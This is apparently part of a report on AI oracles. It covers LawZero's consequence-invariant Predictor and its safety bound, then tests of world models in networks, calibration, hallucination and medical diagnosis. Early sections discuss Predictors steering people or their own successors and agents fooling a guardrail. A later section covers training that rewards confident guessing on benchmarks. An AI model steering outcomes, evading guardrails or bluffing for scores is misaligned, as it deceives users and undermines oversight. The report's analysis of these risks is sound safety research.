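The main safeguard is consequence-invariance, a rule that training may not depend on the real or predicted consequences of publishing the Predictor's answers. The rule covers the quantity that training minimises, the way it adjusts the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. In the bank example, LawZero could not compare two versions of the Predictor by the accuracy of their published forecasts, because the version whose forecast caused the panic might score higher. It could add records of the outcome to the data for a later training run, but could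 not use them to reward the Predictor in the current run.

The Predictor may still learn to predict the consequences of its answers. Training would correct it for misestimating the probability of a panic, but would neither reward nor punish it for causing one.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Roughly, they take futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails, and swap them. Training must work the same way after the swap, so it can't favour either future. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor that steered the number towards 10 would have to push it up when it was below 10 and down when it was above. Swapping up and down turns this into steering towards −10, so a Predictor that treats both directions alike can't steer towards 10.

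The protection is incomplete because, in the same example, the rule doesn't exclude steering the number towards 0, which looks identical after the swap. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the mathematical property by observing the system's behaviour. They leave it to future work to establish exactly how the property relates to the plainer rule about rewards.

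Consequence-invariance doesn't settle which forecast to publish. For this, the Predictor treats each published answer as an intervention in Pearl's sense. If it treated the publication of a 95% forecast as ordinary evidence, it might infer that the bank's accounts were already in a terrible state. Treated as an intervention, the forecast can change what the Predictor expects to happen afterwards, but not what it believes about the past. A forecast $q$ of an event $y$ in context $x$ is self-consistent if

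$$q = Q(y \mid x, do(\text{publish } q))$$

which means that the Predictor would still give the same probability after taking the effect of publishing it into account. In the first bank example, both 0.05 and 0.95 pass this test.

Separate code, which LawZero calls the scaffold, then chooses between them using written rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to choose the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, so the scaffold would publish 0.05. It can also publish nothing. The neural network therefore doesn't choose between possible futures.

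The details of these rules matter. When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the one that comes closest. In the regulator example, if forecasts are whole percentages, the closest is 50%. The bank then fails with probability 95%, a gap of 45 points. A forecast of 51% prompts the regulator to rescue the bank, which lowers the probability of failure to 5%, but the gap is 46 points. A scaffold that only minimised the gap would therefore publish 50%, and the bank would probably fail.

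The system would not be neutral either. Suppose undecided voters back whichever candidate an oracle names as the favourite, and their votes decide the election. A forecast of victory for either candidate would come true if published, so the scaffold would have to pick the winner or publish nothing. Most people would probably prefer it to publish nothing. But silence isn't always safe, for example when a storm is coming, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis.

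### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

A training process might produce a Predictor that steers people by accident, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this. They first choose a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. They call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers would multiply the odds of that event by more than a chosen factor, compared with publishing nothing. This counts only answers that get past a guardrail, which uses the Predictor's own estimates to block answers that seem too risky. Their result is

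$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose we generated an enormous number of untrained Predictors at random and sorted them into bands, so that all those in a band were about equally far from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of a band.

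For illustration, suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most $1{,}000 \times 10^{-9}$, or one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the limit would be 1, which would provide no reassurance.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go by chance. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a game requires 100 such moves, a random player would win with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. In the 2026 paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before serious harm occurred. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and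 the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

However, errors in a neural network are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattering a vulnerable person is harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors had learned this, the dangerous fraction could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, readers have little basis for judging how small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is.

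They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if the properties that make a network easy to train also make its errors dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle would be safe even with bad goals, as long as its rewards worked as intended, whereas LawZero's argument depends on dangerous Predictors being rare.

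Nobody has measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny by finding many dangerous Predictors within one band, but finding none would not prove it, because the dangerous ones might just be hard to find. So the theorem is best read as a precise statement of what LawZero would have to show.

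The result also leaves out several ways in which an oracle could do harm:

- **Misuse.** A person might use an honest Predictor's answers to hurt others.
- **Honest mistakes.** The Predictor might miss a danger because it had too little data or computing power. The theorem also judges danger by the posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would not count.
- **Agents built on top.** Developers could connect the Predictor to a program that acts on its answers, and the combined system could be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

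The analysis covers only one Predictor at a time, so it also doesn't establish that several would be safe together.

### Which criticisms the 2026 paper answers

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI safety, raised many of these problems in response to LawZero's 2025 proposal. One complaint was that a system that ignored the effects of its own words would make worse predictions, because people would act on its answers. The 2026 paper answers this well, since its Predictor would estimate what happens after each possible answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle does not do.

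The critics also doubted that a question has a single correct probability when the answer affects the outcome. Bengio and colleagues reply that there is a single correct probability for each answer the scaffold might publish. This resolves the mathematical problem but leaves open which answer to publish, and that choice may be political.

Another worry was that a system could influence its own successors, because its answers change the world and those changes end up in later training data. LawZero's rules remove any reward for doing this deliberately, and the Predictor would keep no memory between questions, but neither measure prevents an accidental loop. If depositors panicked whenever the system forecast a high risk of bank failure, later versions would correctly learn that banks tend to fail after such forecasts, and developers would need to notice that the forecasts were causing the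 failures.

Some critics suspected that selecting a system for accuracy might produce a hidden agent anyway. The safety bound addresses this suspicion directly, but it can't settle the question without evidence about its two terms. A related objection was that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold such an answer if the Predictor predicted the danger, but it would offer little protection if the Predictor rated the agent as safe.

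The paper has a much weaker answer to critics who fear other people's AI systems. These critics pointed out that a more capable agent might fool LawZero's guardrail about the purpose of its actions. Bengio and colleagues see structural reasons to expect some resistance to deliberate attacks, but their guarantees don't cover such attacks. The paper also doesn't show how a safe oracle would stop a malicious user, or keep a company or country from building agents if it expects to gain more that way. Those problems would remain even if every assumption in the safety argument were true.

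## Whether current systems have a model of the world

A system that had learned only which words usually follow others could still repeat a textbook's explanation of the tides. It would struggle to explain how the tides would behave if the Earth had two moons, because few textbooks answer that. A system with a model of how tides work could calculate the answer.

A good record of predictions doesn't prove that a system has a model of the world. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that two people can have the same track record even if only one grasps how the parts of a subject fit together, and only that person will reliably draw the right conclusions in a new case. Teachers test for this grasp by asking pupils for the principle or posing a hypothetical. Asking for the principle is a weak test for language models, because their training text states most principles many times.

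### How researchers test for a world model

Researchers use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict the effects of an action. Some experimenters look only for a representation of the current state, such as the positions of pieces on a board. Others look for knowledge of how one state leads to the next, which explanations usually also need.

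Researchers can look for a model of the world with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. If a probe can read the positions of the pieces in a board game, the network contains that information but may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the numbers to represent a different board position and check whether the network's output changes to match.

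Researchers can also test a network without looking inside it, by giving it a new task that it could solve only with the right model. They need to choose the task carefully, because a program can do well on some tasks without such a model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignored the board and considered every column equally likely would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

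### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network, later known as Othello-GPT, that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board.

The researchers trained one probe per square to classify that square as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network but only 1.7% of the time on the trained one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that when the researchers altered the network's internal numbers to represent a different board, its predicted moves changed accordingly. So the network was using its representation of the board.

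The simplest kind of probe had done little better than chance. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and that simple probes worked once researchers looked for those labels. A probe can therefore miss a world model that uses concepts the researchers didn't think of.

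Later tests found that such models can be patchy. Two different openings can lead to the same board, and so the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games usually failed to treat such openings alike, while one trained on artificially generated games did well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further to report the whole board. The networks often reported the wrong board, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. They had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

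That knowledge was still useful. A network trained to identify which player had more discs was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not.

### The streets of Manhattan

For their best-known test, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They generated millions of routes, wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and trained networks to predict the next direction. The training data did not include the map. When a network trained on shortest routes gave directions for new trips, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time.

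But if two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, the same onward directions must be possible from both. The network scored 0.10 on a test of whether its directions followed this rule, where a perfect map would score 1. The researchers also drew the map implied by another network's directions, and found streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional slips can't explain this, because adding errors to correct directions at that network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

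The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The table gives the share of trips that still reached the destination by real streets.

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, allowing for varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
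| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on random routes saw the most data, but variety probably mattered more than quantity. The training set of routes with varying traffic was about ten times as large as the set of plain shortest routes, yet the network trained on it handled detours no better. Random routes include places that a sensible driver would avoid, so the network learns what is possible there. Even this network scored only 0.50 on the test with two routes to the same place.

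These were small networks built for the experiment. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different sets of clues alike when they left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can infer little about today's models from that score.

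### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law.

Researchers trained a network to predict orbits using 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already used gravity to predict orbits should have learned this easily.

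Its force predictions were poor. The researchers had a program search for the formula that best described them, and for one sample of solar systems it found

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. This formula doesn't even contain the distance between the planet and its sun. Four other samples produced four other formulas, none of them Newton's. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

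Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without identifying it as a force. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although all three could presumably have recited Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models are no longer current.

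*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the orbit network had failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned this, and without accurate distances it couldn't have worked out the force. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes.

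The networks then predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could see.

| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well a probe could read the force ($R^2$) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| How well a probe could read the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Errors in long-range predictions | larger | smaller |

The network with the long memory fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. The network with the short memory calculated a force. A planet's next position is approximately

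$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $\vec{a}$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. A network that sees only $\vec{r}_t$ and $\vec{r}_{t-1}$ has little choice but to work out $\vec{a}$. The researchers had therefore supplied part of Newton's insight themselves, by deciding that the distant past doesn't matter.

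Suppose a passing comet knocked a planet into a new orbit. The ellipse-fitter would base its forecast partly on positions from before the collision, while the force-calculator would need only two positions from after it. The ellipse-fitter is the better predictor as long as nothing unusual happens, so choosing the network with the smallest errors could mean choosing the worse explainer. But even the force-calculator couldn't predict what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy, because every sun in its training data had the same mass.

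Vafa and colleagues' main finding, that a network can predict orbits accurately without learning about forces, still holds. But their negative result depended on their design choices, so it doesn't show that such networks can't learn about forces.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that define a concept correctly can also use it correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models also had to recognise and produce examples, and edit text to turn it into an example or stop it from being one.

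The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged about 27% of the examples, where guessing would have got 50% wrong. It also failed at 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't fit.

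A person who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, which is why examiners ask for definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams written for people are valid for AI only if AI misunderstands things in the ways people do. Their study would be stronger if they had given people the same tasks, since students who know the definitions might fail some of the game theory problems. They say only that people who understood the concept would not make the mistakes they looked at.

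All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and some of the inconsistency was already disappearing. The researchers asked each model to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a similar gap in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in about 27% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135 cases. The newer GPT-5-mini described it about as often and carried it out in about 15% of cases. This suggests that the gap is narrowing, but both models are small and cheap, so the result is weaker evidence of how large the gap is in the best systems.

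### Games and physics that nobody has written about

A current model may have read about Othello, Manhattan and Newton, so researchers increasingly invent worlds for it to explore. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people and five leading models explored 43 small grid worlds, then had to predict hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule had changed, or reach a goal. People did nearly as well as possible, while the models often failed. People also restarted the worlds more often, a sensible way to test guesses about cause and effect.

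The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions or stated goals. ARC Prize (2026), which makes the test, reported at its release in March that people scored 100% and the best AI systems 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the most common failure "true local effect, false world model". For example, a model would identify that a button rotated an object but be wrong about how the game worked.

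Progress has been fast. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model translated the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without help. This is close to what an explaining oracle needs to do, since the model found a rule it had not been given and wrote it down in a form people can check.

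Language models perform worse when nobody sets them a goal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put models in simulated worlds where, for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly. The models could build tools and run any experiments they liked, but they did not investigate some oddities and only partly identified the altered laws. *World Agent* (2026) tested whether eight models could keep track of events and their consequences in an unfolding story. All eight were weakest at checking causal relations.

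### A proof that capable agents need a world model

These experiments find gaps, but a mathematical result suggests that the gaps must close as systems become more capable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its surroundings.

Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states. It can see the whole state, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as finding an engineer and then raising the alarm. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at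 most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a lever turns on a light with some unknown probability, and the agent may aim either for more than $k$ flashes in 100 pulls or for at most $k$. A competent agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switch when $k$ is large. If it switches at about $k = 30$, we can infer from its behaviour that the lever works about 30% of the time. With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the formula limits the error to about 7 percentage points. With goals of 10,001 steps, the limit is 0.7 points.

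The street-map results are compatible with this because the theorem covers only agents that succeed across a wide range of goals, and the networks trained on shortest routes failed as soon as detours took them somewhere unfamiliar. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no model. An oracle has no goals to achieve in the world, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has a model either.

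The theorem also doesn't show that an agent can explain anything. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. In their experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, a full model is a table of 2,000 probabilities, which would explain little. The agent could achieve all its goals without knowing which of two correlated things causes the other. The theorem doesn't cover worlds that the agent sees only in part, and most questions worth asking an oracle concern such worlds.

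### Systems built around a world model

Some researchers would rather build a world model deliberately than hope that one emerges. LeCun, who values predictive models even when they explain nothing, launched AMI Labs in March 2026 to go beyond language models. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that systems that manipulate language "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

LeCun's design, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), has two parts that learn together. An encoder turns a video into a compact set of numbers, and a predictor forecasts how those numbers will change. The encoder can leave out details such as the leaves on a tree, so the predictor doesn't have to forecast them. LeCun and Manyika explain that the main difficulty is that the encoder might output the same numbers for every video, which would make prediction easy but the system useless.

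Other developers train simulators that generate video. Google's Genie 3 can keep an artificial world consistent for minutes, and the self-driving car company Waymo has built a simulation tool on it, according to the blog post *World models*. The same post describes IntPhys 2, a test of the ability to judge whether the events in a short video are physically possible. People are right 85% to 95% of the time, while the models it covers did little better than guessing.

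Neither design puts what it has learned into words. JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, and a video simulator can show a bridge collapsing but can't identify a weak bolt as the cause. Its users would get a prediction without an explanation, much as they would from Deutsch's oracle. Developers could attach a language model to describe the results, but the description might come from the model's training text and not from the simulator.

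Language models can serve as world models that predict in words. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, which writes out the likely result of each possible click on a web page before choosing one. People can read these predictions, but according to the survey, such systems inherit language models' tendency to make up facts and their trouble with precise numbers and physical situations.

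A more direct route is to extract a formula from a trained network. Vafa and colleagues note that other researchers have recovered Newton's law of gravity this way from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into it. Liu and colleagues didn't build those laws into their networks. One of the networks learned the force law but couldn't output it, and they found the force only because they knew to look for it. They suggest adding a second network that would search the first for simple relationships and write them out.

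### What a system would have to show

The most relevant test so far is *DiscoverPhysics* (2026). It puts an AI system in a simulated world with an unknown force law and lets it run a limited number of experiments. The system must then submit a program that predicts how objects will move and a short written explanation. According to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), the program has to work on new cases, and an AI grader scores the explanation from 0 to 10 against an expert's list of what it should contain. Scoring the two separately shows whether a system predicts well without being able to explain why, or explains fluently but submits a program that fails.

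Even if a system scored high on both its explanation and its program, the two might not express the same model. Examiners could check by changing the force law and seeing whether both change to match, or by asking someone to predict the result of a new experiment from the explanation alone.

A system would also have to find the right level of description. *Beyond World Models* (2025) discusses a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. A simulator that tracked every domino could predict perfectly which ones would fall when the computer tested 641. But the dominoes fall in that pattern because 641 is prime, and a list of standing and fallen dominoes doesn't include that fact.

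Language models are well placed to supply such concepts, and they can already write models that a computer can run, but it is less certain that these are the right models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models could turn descriptions of games into formal models. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own version. Some of the others may have been reasonable alternatives, since one description can fit several models. Current systems can therefore discover and state some rules that nobody has told them, but people can't yet assume that a clearly stated model is correct.

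## Whether the answers are right and the stated confidence is accurate

People who consult an oracle usually can't check its answers, so they must rely on its record on questions that someone has checked. The usual summary is the share of answers that were right. This leaves out how much confidence the system expressed in its wrong answers, whether rewording the question would have changed its answer, and whether it responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

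### Measuring reliability

To measure calibration, researchers ask a system to state its confidence in each answer. They then group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a system is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 30 points. A common way to combine the gaps is

$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(c_b - a_b)^2}$$

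where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers and has average confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$.

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test with 2,500 questions of expert knowledge, score models on both accuracy and calibration. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these results for the four most accurate models as of 1 May 2026:

| Model | Answers that were right | Calibration error |
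|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 41% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36% | 47 points |

These calibration errors are very large. A system that was right 46% of the time and gave 97% confidence for every answer would have an error of 51 points. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate than Gemini but much better calibrated, so a careful user might well have preferred it.

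The exam probably makes calibration look worse than it usually is, because its makers chose questions that leading models of the time had got wrong. Newer models have also replaced all four. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on more ordinary multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Models' stated confidence may therefore be least trustworthy on the hardest questions, which are the ones people would most want to ask an oracle.

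Researchers test consistency by asking the same question in several ways. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models 2,365 school science questions in 32 versions that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Some accurate models were still inconsistent across versions. Results from a single version also didn't reliably show which questions a model tends to get wrong. Their reliability was at most 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Averaging all 32 versions raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

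Checking consistency is especially useful when nobody has an answer key. If a system answers yes and then no to the same factual question, one of the answers must be wrong. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) put 119 positions to eight models ten times each and found that a model's answers disagreed with each other 13% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A low rate doesn't show that the answers are right, since a system can make the same mistake every time.

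A system can also abstain, which prevents errors but makes it less useful. A system that declined every question would never be wrong, so an error rate means little unless the testers also report how many questions the system declined.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Language models often generate plausible but false answers when they could respond "I don't know." Researchers call these answers hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to how developers train and test the models.

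The errors begin when a network learns to predict text. Suppose it has to complete a sentence giving the birthday of someone its training text barely mentions. It has learned that a date comes next, but it can't distinguish the right date from the other 364, so it will probably produce a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. A network that can't tell the true statements on some subject from the false ones will sometimes write false ones.

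Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including Humanity's Last Exam, which measures calibration separately.

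A penalty for wrong answers changes what a sensible system should do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is more than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 0$, the threshold is 0 and the system should always guess. With $k = 3$, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and with $k = 9$ only if it is more than 90% sure.

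Imagine two systems with the same knowledge taking a test of 100 questions. Each has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of the questions and a 25% chance on the other 40. One answers everything, while the other leaves the 40 hard questions blank. On average, they would score as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score if $k = 0$ | Score if $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | −32 |
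| Leaves the hard ones blank | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The guesser scores higher under ordinary grading, although it makes eleven times as many errors. Developers who want to top the leaderboard therefore have a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the makers of the leading tests should change the scoring. They think adding more hallucination tests would achieve less, because developers would keep competing on the old ones.

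The right penalty depends on the use. Someone doing a pub quiz loses nothing by guessing, while a nurse asking about a dose might want $k$ to be 1,000. An oracle would ideally let its users set the penalty. But the rule works only if the system's confidence is accurate. With $k = 3$, a system that claims 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. LawZero's standard of epistemic caution also addresses this kind of overconfidence.

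According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct one, so "I don't know" also counts as a failure. A calculator that does sums and declines everything else would fail by that definition, even though it never gives a false answer. The proof therefore rules out an oracle that answers every question correctly, but it doesn't rule out one that declines to answer when it is unsure.

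### Why long explanations are harder to get right

The abstention rule treats each answer as a single claim, but an explanation usually contains many. If an explanation has 20 independent steps and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

So about one in three such explanations contains a mistake. For the whole explanation to be 95% likely to be right, each step would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right.

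The steps in a real explanation are seldom independent. If they all rest on the same premise, they tend to be right or wrong together. This makes a flawless explanation more likely, with 98% as the upper limit, but it also means that one bad premise can make every step wrong. An oracle that can't supply a formal proof should give its confidence in the explanation as a whole and point out the weakest step.

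### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models can get easy questions right every time. Most people can answer its 544 questions without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

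The best five of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently right answers across repeated tries and the variations, those five averaged 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Each of the five models solved every family of tasks in the exam at least once when given four chances, so they were able to do every kind of task, and their failures were lapses. A small chance of a lapse on each try is enough to produce a drop of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time.

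A model can correct most random errors by answering a question three times and reporting the majority answer. If all its errors were random, it would then be right 99.7% of the time. But errors on the same question often have a common cause. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a picture the same way each time, asking again will make the mistake look more certain without correcting it.

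These figures overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. Still, the results show that even the newest models have weak spots.

People may no longer have any lead over AI models on easy text-only questions. People used to outscore every model on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The makers have since crossed out their website's claim that people do better than every model they have tested.

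### Diagnosing difficult cases

A striking comparison with human experts comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes the simulation, which presents 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* step by step. The doctor or AI system being tested decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested. This is a much better test of an oracle than a multiple-choice exam because it includes working out what information is needed.

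EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone. In practice, specialists or teams would usually handle cases like the ones in the journal, and Microsoft didn't test either. Physicians scored 14 points higher when they could look things up, which suggests that working conditions matter a great deal. The study therefore shows that the system beats a single generalist by a wide margin, but not that it beats the specialists and teams at a good hospital.

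Much of the success came from the underlying language models. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives these scores on the difficult cases:

| Language model | On its own | Within MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |

Without Microsoft's system, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5, so a hospital that upgrades its model cannot assume that every kind of answer will improve. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the system.

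Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another medical study with a similar result, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. But Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the other conditions that might explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Doctors use that list to express uncertainty and to show colleagues what else to test for if the leading diagnosis is wrong, so an oracle that is weak at producing it is harder to use safely.

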